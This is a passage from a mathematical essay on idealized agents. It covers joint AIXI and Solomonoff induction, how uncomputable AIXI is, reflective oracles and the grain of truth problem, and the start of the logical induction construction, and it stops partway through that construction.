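Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* gives an example of a problem that a better theory would have to handle. Someone has a program called the universe, with one function missing. You write the missing function, the completed program runs, and you are scored on how well your function learns the universe program. It is unclear what learning would mean here, because the learner is part of the program it has to learn.

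A missing guarantee does not prove that an agent will do badly. The most direct repair is *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so the hypotheses must also explain the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers usually assumed this repair would fail, without proving it.

Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that copies the agent's last action, so action 1 produces percept 1. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this because one of its programs takes the actions as input and copies them. But the joint mixture can fail to learn it. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable infinite sequence of actions, the probability the joint mixture assigns to the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

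Some programs output a few bits and then nothing more, so Solomonoff's probabilities for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" can add up to less than 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov explain that the missing probability in the 2011 example is lost this way and doesn't go to the wrong percept. Dividing both probabilities by their sum removes the gap. Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint mixture then learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are.

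This positive result also came from the 2011 paper, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov found that its proof relied on a private communication, and they could find no public version of that communication. They give a new proof that includes rates of learning. The sum of the squared errors on the predictable bits is finite, but its bound grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows linearly. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. They also think that the negative result holds for some versions of Solomonoff's mixture but not all.

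Both results allow an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the harmful sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open what happens when the environment is random.

Another approach is to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it includes the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. These predictions converge to the truth if the class contains the actual universe, including the agent. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

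### Dependence on the programming language

After ten zeros, most people expect another zero. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Neth points out that in another language, the second program could be shorter, and Solomonoff's predictor for that language might then expect a one.

Neth shows that two replies to objections against Solomonoff priors conflict. The usual reply to the objection that the prior depends on the choice of language is that priors based on different languages almost surely agree in the long run. The reply to the objection that nobody can compute these priors is that we can use computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then they may disagree forever. Agreement therefore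 isn't guaranteed, though the approximations people would actually use may still agree.

The choice of language matters more for an agent, because it observes only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a bad choice can cause AIXI to misbehave permanently. For any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a *dogmatic prior* that gives most of its weight to environments where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that doing so would not have led to zero reward forever. Long-run convergence doesn't solve this problem, so anyone defending this approach needs a reason to prefer some languages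 over others.

### Whether short programs deserve more weight

Sterkenburg objects to the common claim that Solomonoff induction mathematically justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because the guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity. The argument in the three-hypothesis example used only the fact that the true hypothesis had a positive weight, so we could swap the weights and still get a finite bound. Wyeth and Hutter give 1/(i(i + 1)) as a possible weight for the i-th hypothesis in a list, a formula that doesn't include the hypothesis's length.

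One reply is that some preference for short programs is unavoidable. If infinitely many weights add up to 1, only finitely many can exceed any given threshold, so all programs beyond some length must have weights below it. But this argument allows any preference among the programs short enough for anyone to write, and it holds in every programming language, including those that favour ten zeros followed by ones.

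Another reply is empirical. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points to a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and neural networks that favour simple functions. Sterkenburg accepts that this preference may help explain why the networks learn well, but notes that the paper's measure of simplicity comes from a particular compression algorithm. One would still have to explain why that kind of simplicity suits the data, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't do that.

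## How uncomputable are the idealized agents?

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's actions, but a program can approach a string's Kolmogorov complexity from above. For some other quantities, no program can do even this. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) worked out which of the idealized agents a program can approach. They require that an ordinary program be able to approximate any "perfect agent", arguing that an ideal is otherwise useless in practice.

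### Oracles and levels

An *oracle machine* is a program with one extra instruction that solves any instance of a fixed problem in a single step. With a halting oracle, the problem is whether a given ordinary program stops on a given input. Nobody can build a halting oracle, but oracles let us compare problems that no program can solve.

We could use a halting oracle to settle whether PA is consistent by checking whether a program that searches PA's proofs for a contradiction ever stops. However, the proof that no program can solve the halting problem still works if we give every program in it a halting oracle. So no program with a halting oracle can decide, for every program with a halting oracle, whether it stops. That takes a stronger oracle, but programs with the stronger oracle have a halting problem that they can't solve either, and so on without end.

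The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts questions by their form. We start with a property that a program can check and count the alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" in front of it.

| Question | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does program p stop? | There is a t such that p stops within t steps. | Σ₁ |
| Is PA consistent? | For all n, n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. | Π₁ |
| Does p stop on only finitely many inputs? | There is a b such that for all x above b and all t, p does not stop on x within t steps. | Σ₂ |
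| Does p stop on every input? | For all x, there is a t such that p stops on x within t steps. | Π₂ |

Σ means the first block is "there is", and Π means it is "for all". The third question has two "for all"s in a row, which count as one block because a single number can code a pair. A question is at level Δₙ if we can write it in both Σₙ and Πₙ form. The Δ₁ questions are the computable ones, since we can search for a proof of "yes" and a proof of "no" side by side until we find one.

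Strictly, the levels apply to families of questions. PA is either consistent or not, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. But no program can decide consistency for every theory whose axioms a program can recognise.

Post's theorem connects the two approaches. A question is Σ₂ exactly when a program with a halting oracle can confirm every "yes", and Π₂ exactly when such a program can confirm every "no". For example, whether p stops on every input is a Π₂ question. We can ask the oracle about one input at a time, and we will eventually find an exception if there is one, but if there is none, we will go on asking forever.

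### Answers that a program may revise

We can get the right answer to the halting problem without an oracle if we are allowed to change our minds. We answer "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, but as long as it is "no", we can't tell whether it is final.

A function f is *limit computable* if some program takes an input x and a stage number k and outputs estimates that approach f(x) as k grows. If f takes whole-number values, the estimate changes only finitely often. If f takes real values, the digits may keep changing, but the estimate eventually stays within any margin of f(x) we choose.

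A function is *lower semicomputable* if there are estimates that approach it and never decrease. Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable, because its estimates never increase. If a function is both, its true value always lies between the two estimates, and we can stop once they are close enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this "arbitrary pre-specified precision" with the "arbitrary but unknown precision" of limit-computable functions.

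Joseph Shoenfield's *limit lemma* states that a function with whole-number values is limit computable if and only if a program with a halting oracle can compute it. The yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer make up level Δ₂.

To prove one direction, suppose that a program computes f with a halting oracle. At stage k, we run it for k steps and answer its oracle queries ourselves, saying that a program halts if it has halted within k steps. The real computation makes only finitely many queries, and our answer to each changes at most once. When k is large enough, all our answers are right, and so is the output.

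For the other direction, suppose a program outputs estimates that eventually settle. At each stage, we ask the oracle whether a search for a later, different estimate would ever stop. When the oracle answers "no", the current estimate is final.

Whether a program stops on every input is not limit computable. Suppose a program R gives revisable answers to this question. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program p that, on input n, goes through R's answers about p itself from stage n on and stops at the first "no". If R settles on "yes", it never answers "no" after some stage, so p runs forever on every input beyond that stage. If R settles on "no", p always finds a "no" and stops on every input. R is wrong about p in both cases.

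### Where the agents stand

The table gives Leike and Hutter's results. Its last two rows describe an agent that already knows its environment, which must be computable and never stop producing percepts.

| Quantity or agent | Level | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior, M(x) | Σ₁ (lower semicomputable) | Approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next bit | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Approach it, with estimates that may rise and fall |
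| AIXI, exactly optimal | At most Δ₃ | No general method known |
| AIXI, within a small error ε | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Eventually settle on a near-optimal action |
| Agent that knows its environment, exactly optimal | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Eventually settle on the best action |
| Agent that knows its environment, within ε | Δ₁ (computable) | Calculate a near-optimal action and stop |

To approximate M(x), we run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length of p) to a running total each time we find a program p whose output begins with x, so the total can only rise.

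A prediction is harder because it is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and both parts rise as we find more programs, so the estimate can fall as well as rise. Suppose the programs found so far whose output begins with x have a total weight of 1/4, and half of that weight belongs to programs that continue with 1, so the estimate is 1/2. Finding a program of weight 1/4 that continues with 0 lowers the estimate to (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. Finding another of weight 1/4 that continues with 1 raises it back to (3/8)/(3/4) = 1/2.

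Dividing the two predictions for the next bit by their sum, so that they add up to 1, keeps them limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that a prior that counts only the programs that produce infinitely many bits is not limit computable for at least one programming language. They expect the same for every language. The difficulty is that a program p produces infinitely many bits only if, for every n, there is a time by which p has output n bits, and whether this holds is a Π₂ question, like whether p stops on every input.

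AIXI is uncomputable in every programming language. If some program computed AIXI's actions, we could write an environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else. AIXI gives this computable environment some positive weight w, which never falls because the environment's predictions always come true. AIXI eventually learns that its own policy gets no reward there, and expects an average reward below w from that policy. But the expected average reward from deviating is at least w, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

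### Why ties between actions matter

AIXI's expected reward for each action is limit computable. Suppose two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.6. Once both estimates are within 0.04 of the truth, the first action is ahead and stays ahead. If both are worth exactly 0.6, the estimates may be 0.61 and 0.60, then 0.599 and 0.601. An agent that follows the current leader may then switch back and forth forever. An agent that always takes the first action in a tie can't tell whether the actions are tied or the second is better by a tiny amount.

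A construction by Leike and Hutter shows how hard it can be to detect a tie. When it is applied to programs that stop on every input, the agent sees a number n and presses one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The right button makes the environment draw a hidden number i, where every number has a positive probability, and run the nth program on input i. The right button gives the same reward as the left if the program stops, and nothing more if it doesn't.

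The right button is as good as the left if the nth program stops on every input, and worse otherwise. So an exactly optimal agent that presses right in a tie presses right exactly when the nth program stops on every input. We have seen that no limit-computable procedure can decide this for every n, so the agent is not limit-computable. An agent that presses left in a tie can always press left, so for that agent we would swap the buttons.

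Allowing a small error removes the problem. With a halting oracle, we can estimate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate, which is at most ε worse than the best. By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can eventually settle on the same choice. Leike and Hutter note that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so allowing the error makes little difference.

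The abstracts of the 2017 paper and of Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of AIXI*, both state that AIXI is not limit computable, but the proofs establish this only for an older definition. For the version in the table, Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable and at most Δ₃, so a program could compute it with an oracle one level above the halting oracle. The button game was built for the proof, and its ties may not occur in the mixture of all environments that AIXI plans with. Wyeth and Hutter therefore write only that exact AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ₃. They add that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle has an anytime algorithm that uses random choices.

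The older definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and another gives 0.01, followed by zeros forever. An agent that knows this and uses the older definition chooses the second action. The agent also has to work out whether a future goes on forever, and for at least one programming language this makes even near-optimal AIXI impossible to approximate. Leike and Hutter's newer definition fixes both faults by counting every reward the agent receives.

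A near-optimal version of AIXI can be limit computable and still learn badly, because a dogmatic prior can stop it from exploring. Leike and Hutter also describe a limit-computable agent that explores enough, based on Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. The agent explores for a while when the amount it expects to learn is above a threshold, and otherwise takes one step to earn reward. The threshold falls over time, but slowly enough that exploration becomes rare. With suitable discounting of future rewards, the average gap between the future reward this agent can expect and the best achievable shrinks to zero over time in every computable environment, including random ones.

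### What an anytime algorithm is worth

Leike and Hutter compare limit computability to having an *anytime algorithm*, which we can stop at any time for a provisional answer. The answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

No program can calculate how long to wait before a "no" to the halting problem is final. If one could, we could run any program for that long and solve the halting problem. Solomonoff's predictions have the same difficulty, though less obviously. A short program has a large weight, but it may run for an extremely long time before it outputs the data seen so far. Until then, it contributes nothing to the estimate, and we can't tell that it is missing.

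A longer run doesn't always give a better answer either. In the ratio example, if the true value is 1/2, the first estimate was right and the second was worse. Only estimates that approach from one side, like those for M(x), improve steadily. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved statements, also revise their estimates in both directions, although each stage is computable.

An agent also has to act before its calculation has settled. If it runs the anytime algorithm for a fixed number of steps before each action, it is a computable agent, no matter how large that number is. If the environment from the proof that AIXI is uncomputable contained a copy of this agent, it would give the agent no reward, forever.

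Solomonoff's mixture becomes computable if we include only programs up to a certain length and give each a time limit. The calculation then finishes after a known number of steps, but the guarantee of learning covers only sources whose programs meet both limits.

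## How do topological fixed points let agents reason about each other?

An agent that does the opposite of what a predictor outputs defeats any predictor that must answer "cooperate" or "defect". A predictor that may answer with a probability can be correct if the agent acts at random, for example by predicting "it cooperates with probability 1/2". In many such situations, theorems from topology, the study of continuity and shape, guarantee that correct probabilities exist.

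### Why the liar can have a probability

The liar sentence is "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. It would need a truth value that "not" leaves unchanged, but "not" swaps true and false, the only two values. Suppose instead that truth values can be any numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and that "not" turns x into 1 − x. Then "not" leaves 1/2 unchanged, so the liar sentence can consistently have the value 1/2.

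The diagonal constructions in earlier sections, which Lawvere's theorem unifies, obtain a fixed point by applying something to itself. They produce a contradiction when applied to "not", which has no fixed point among true and false. Topological fixed-point theorems need no self-application, only a continuous function and a set of values with the right shape.

To see why in one dimension, let f be a continuous function that maps each number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Its graph fits in a square whose diagonal, from the bottom left corner to the top right, is the line y = x. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(x) = x.

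*Brouwer's theorem* extends this to any finite number of dimensions: every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point. The same is not true of every shape. If we keep only the circle at the edge of a disc, a small rotation moves every point.

Agents' choices often jump, however. Let f(x) be 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it. Whether we set f(1/2) to 0 or to 1, the graph jumps over the diagonal. But if we allow every value from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, a vertical line joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

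*Kakutani's theorem* covers functions like this, which give each point a set of permitted values. The domain must be closed, bounded and convex (containing the whole line segment between any two of its points). Each set of permitted values must be convex and non-empty, and the function's graph must include its boundary. Under these conditions, some point is one of its own permitted values.

### Probability in place of truth

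*Tarski's theorem* states that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. If one existed, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to "I am not true", which could be neither true nor false. Adding a new symbol for truth doesn't help if the symbol must also apply to sentences that contain it.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes two common responses. One is to define truth for a language only in a richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but then the language has no formula that picks out those sentences and no bound on how many there are. The draft, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, instead replaces the symbol for truth with a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. It later became *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

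The agent's probability function P gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. These probabilities are coherent, so theorems get probability 1 and equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. P also obeys a *reflection principle*: for any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then the agent gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

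The hard case is a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose the agent's probability for G is below 1. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that it is below 1.
2. That is equivalent to G, so the agent is certain of G, which contradicts line 1.
3. So the agent's probability for G is exactly 1.
4. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", the agent is also certain that its probability for G is below 1.

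The agent wrongly believes that its own P(G) is below 1, but only by an infinitely small amount. The reflection principle makes it certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, the agent would also have to be certain that P(G) is exactly 1, and the principle would be inconsistent.

Kakutani's theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist. For each coherent assignment P, the permitted values are the coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". An assignment that is one of its own permitted values obeys the reflection principle. The conditions of the theorem hold:

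- **Non-empty:** we can always interpret the symbol P as the actual assignment.
- **Convex:** if two assignments are certain of a statement, so is any average of them.
- **Includes its boundary:** a strict inequality that holds for P also holds for every assignment close enough to P. This would fail with ≤.

The result gives an agent only limited self-trust, because the agent can't be certain that its own probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle. If it were certain, it could work through lines 1 to 3 itself and conclude that P(G) is 1, but by line 4 it is certain that P(G) is below 1.

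### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the same idea for programs that need to predict each other. A query to their oracle consists of a program M, which may call the same oracle, and a fraction p. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
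- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can try to make the oracle wrong by asking it whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputting the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1, meaning yes, with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, then 1 − q would be below 1/2 and the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make q 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make q 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to randomize.

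Suppose two agents play matching pennies. The first wins $1 if both choose heads or both choose tails, and the second wins $1 if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second agents choose heads. The first agent expects to win y dollars by choosing heads and 1 − y dollars by choosing tails, so it asks the oracle whether y is above 1/2 and chooses heads if the answer is 1. The second agent asks whether 1 − x is above 1/2 and also chooses heads if the answer is 1.

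1. If y is above 1/2, the first agent always chooses heads. The second then always chooses tails, so y is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If y is below 1/2, the first agent always chooses tails. The second then always chooses heads, so y is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So y is 1/2. For the second agent to mix its choices, the oracle must be randomizing, so 1 − x is 1/2 too.

Both agents therefore choose heads half the time. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategy for each player, possibly random, in which no player could do better on average by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on their queries. For every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with two actions per player and fractional payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play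 it.

Ordinary game theory starts from a list of players. These agents don't need one, because each asks only about a program that describes its whole world, and other agents can be anywhere in that program. But each agent varies its own action while holding the rest of the world fixed, so two of them defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even if they are copies of each other, whereas two FairBots cooperate.

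### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof uses two infinite lists of numbers from 0 to 1. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The proof takes any guess at both lists and corrects it.

1. For each query (M, p), compare p with M's number on the program list. The corrected answer is 1 if M's number is larger and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is permitted.
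2. For each program, run one step. If the program has stopped, use its output. Otherwise, use the number listed for the program in its new state. If the step was a coin toss or a call to the oracle, average over the possible results.

These corrections satisfy the conditions of the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, so some pair of lists is among its own permitted corrections. The list of answers in that pair is a reflective oracle.

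A program that runs forever also gets a number, and since it never produces an output, many numbers may be acceptable. Because every program has a number, we can replace any program with one that stops with probability 1. Suppose M's number is 0.7. We ask the oracle whether M's number is above 1/2, and the oracle returns 1. We then toss a coin. On heads we output that answer, and on tails we repeat the procedure on the interval from 1/2 to 1, where 0.7 is 40% of the way up. The total probability of outputting 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the procedure takes two rounds on average.

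### The converse Lawvere problem

By Lawvere's theorem, if a table contains every possible row, then every operation on its entries has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem shows that every continuous operation on the numbers from 0 to 1 has a fixed point. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, asked whether Brouwer's result can also be explained by such a table. The *converse Lawvere problem* is to find a space A and a continuous map from A onto all the continuous functions from A to [0, 1].

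If the points of A are agents, each agent's row could give its probability of cooperating with every agent. A solution to a slightly stronger version of the problem would provide a *true FairBot*, which cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. If the opponent aims to cooperate with probability one minus FairBot's, both cooperate half the time.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) solves both versions by replacing "continuous" with "computable with a reflective oracle". Each row comes from a program, adjusted as above so that it stops with probability 1, and every computable row of probabilities appears in the table. Flipping the diagonal gives a row already in the table, with 1/2 where it crosses the diagonal. This lets Eisenstat derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's, but he notes that the derivation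 is circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem.

*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) claims to prove that no such A exists for topological spaces. It argues that Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point, whereas Brouwer's theorem in general has no constructive proof. But the argument needs a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself that lacks a fixed point in a model of RCA₀, a weak system of analysis. There is no such function, because RCA₀ proves that every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. The known examples begin in two dimensions, so the proof as written doesn't settle the question.

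### The grain of truth problem

The agents in matching pennies know the game and each other's programs. Agents that instead have to learn how others behave need a prior over strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game who respond optimally to their beliefs eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

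The condition is hard to meet because the other agents are responding optimally to their own beliefs. We need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move.

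Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy, and it also contains best responses to its own members.

1. A program with the oracle can approximate the Bayesian mixture of the whole class from below. The oracle then assigns any missing probability, so the mixture is itself in the class.
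2. A program with the oracle can calculate the expected reward of each action under that mixture to any precision.
3. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle which is worth more. If they are tied, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal.

Ties made exactly optimal agents hard to compute in the previous section, but they are harmless here because the agent doesn't have to detect them.

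Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm guesses answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether the guesses violate the rules. If it finds no violation, it extends the guess to query k + 1, and if no extension works, it backtracks. The guesses eventually settle because there are finitely many options at each level and, since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of guesses never fails.

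A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know which game they are in. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two agents play matching pennies repeatedly. The first cycles through heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but neither agent experiments because each has a dogmatic prior against changing its policy.

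Agents that use *Thompson sampling* avoid this. Each agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable multi-agent environment where all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing almost a best response approaches 1. The agents still may not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

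### Later extensions

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, report that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. They supply the missing proof for ordinary Bayesian players in known repeated games, where mixed equilibria can arise even though nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize. They also keep the result for unknown games, and all their solutions are limit computable.

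Because the agents of Meulemans and colleagues also predict their own actions, an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent facing its exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore cooperate, unlike the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues. A Solomonoff-style prior also favours worlds with similar agents, because one description can cover several of them. With a grain of truth, these agents converge to policies that are almost best responses to their own beliefs, which is weaker than a best response to how the other agents would actually react.

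*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses reflective oracles only for prediction. Solomonoff's predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses, and this remains true when both have access to a deterministic oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is in the class of hypotheses it considers.

This helps when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter's environment that copies the agent's last action has this form, and the ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn it. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own probabilities for the odd ones. This hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor can't do much worse than it over the whole sequence. Since both assign the same probabilities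 to the odd bits, any difference comes from the even ones. If p is the probability that the predictor gives to each correct even bit, the sum of ln(1/p) over the even bits is at most (k + c) ln 2, where k is the length of the rule's program and c is a constant.

The errors 1 − p therefore have a finite sum, and the bound grows only linearly with k. For the rescaled version of Solomonoff's mixture, which needs no oracle, Bauwens and Kuznetsov found that this sum can grow without limit.

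### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that the agents share one oracle, but there are many reflective oracles. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle leads both to keep left, and another leads both to keep right. If the drivers use different oracles, they collide, even though both oracles satisfy the rules. The rules cover only programs that call the same oracle, so the first driver's oracle is correct about what the second driver would do with that oracle, but not about what the second driver does with a different one.

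When two true FairBots play each other, each cooperates exactly as often as the other, so every probability of cooperation from 0 to 1 is consistent. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on the oracle. Löb's theorem, by contrast, guarantees that two proof-based FairBots cooperate, even if they use different theories, as long as those theories have enough in common.

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. The theory thus shows that consistent mutual beliefs exist and that agents can use them, but it assumes the agents have already settled on the same ones. Kakutani's theorem doesn't help them choose, because it doesn't construct a fixed point or select one when there are several.

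Agents could try to agree by all running the limit-computable search. They would need the same ordering of the queries and the same rule for which guess to try first, since a different choice could lead to a different oracle. They would also have to act before the search had settled, with no signal of when it had, so two agents that stopped at different stages could still rely on different answers.

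## How does logical induction assign probabilities to unproved statements?

An agent that has no oracle and no time to run another program to the end still needs some expectation about what that program will do. The 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a simpler example of the same problem. Most people who haven't calculated it would give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7. They could improve that estimate by calculating, without observing anything new in the world.

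A reasoner who obeys the rules of ordinary probability theory can't give a probability of 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. Call this claim φ. The rules require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, PA proves it, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, φ must too. If φ is false, a similar argument gives it probability 0.

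*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this observation at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. One proposed fix is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B, but that doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

Logical induction adapts a well-known betting argument for the rules of probability. Someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, that together lose money whatever happens. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that this argument sets too high a standard for a reasoner, because a bookmaker can build a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the bookmaker's computing time.

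### A market in sentences

We can picture logical induction as a market that sets a price for every sentence of PA each day. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.

Meanwhile, a slow proof search publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Good prices predict what the search will publish later.

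A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices, and the market must accept every order at its listed prices. The program's running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose a careless market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof search publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader's position develops as follows:

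1. After 99 days, the trader has spent $49.50. As far as the published theorems show, the shares could still be worthless, so its worst possible position is a loss of $49.50.
2. On day 100, it buys its hundredth share and the theorem appears. Its shares are now worth $100 and cost $50, so it is $50 ahead.
3. From then on, it gains 50 cents every day without limit.

We judge a trader's position on a given day by considering every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the values of its holdings under these assignments never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit over time. A *logical inductor* is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Such a trader may still make some money, but not an unlimited amount at limited risk.

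A trader can exploit a market even with shares that never pay out. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con, so shares in Con and "not Con" never pay out. Suppose the market always prices Con at 20 cents and "not Con" at 30 cents. A trader that buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a pair that is worth $1 under every assignment, and it can do this every day.

### Why trades must depend continuously on prices

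PA can describe any computable market, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys a share of χ on that day if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If it buys, χ is true, and it gains more than 50 cents. If it sells, χ is false, and it keeps at least 50 cents. The trader would exploit every market by repeating this with a new sentence each time the previous bet is settled, so logical inductors could not exist.

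Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and move gradually from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at 50 cents. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with limited precision, though each can choose that precision.

### Building a logical inductor

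The construction combines all the traders into one and then sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

1. **List the traders.** No program can always tell whether another runs in polynomial time. The construction instead lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it reaches the limit its polynomial sets. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trades that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in this list.
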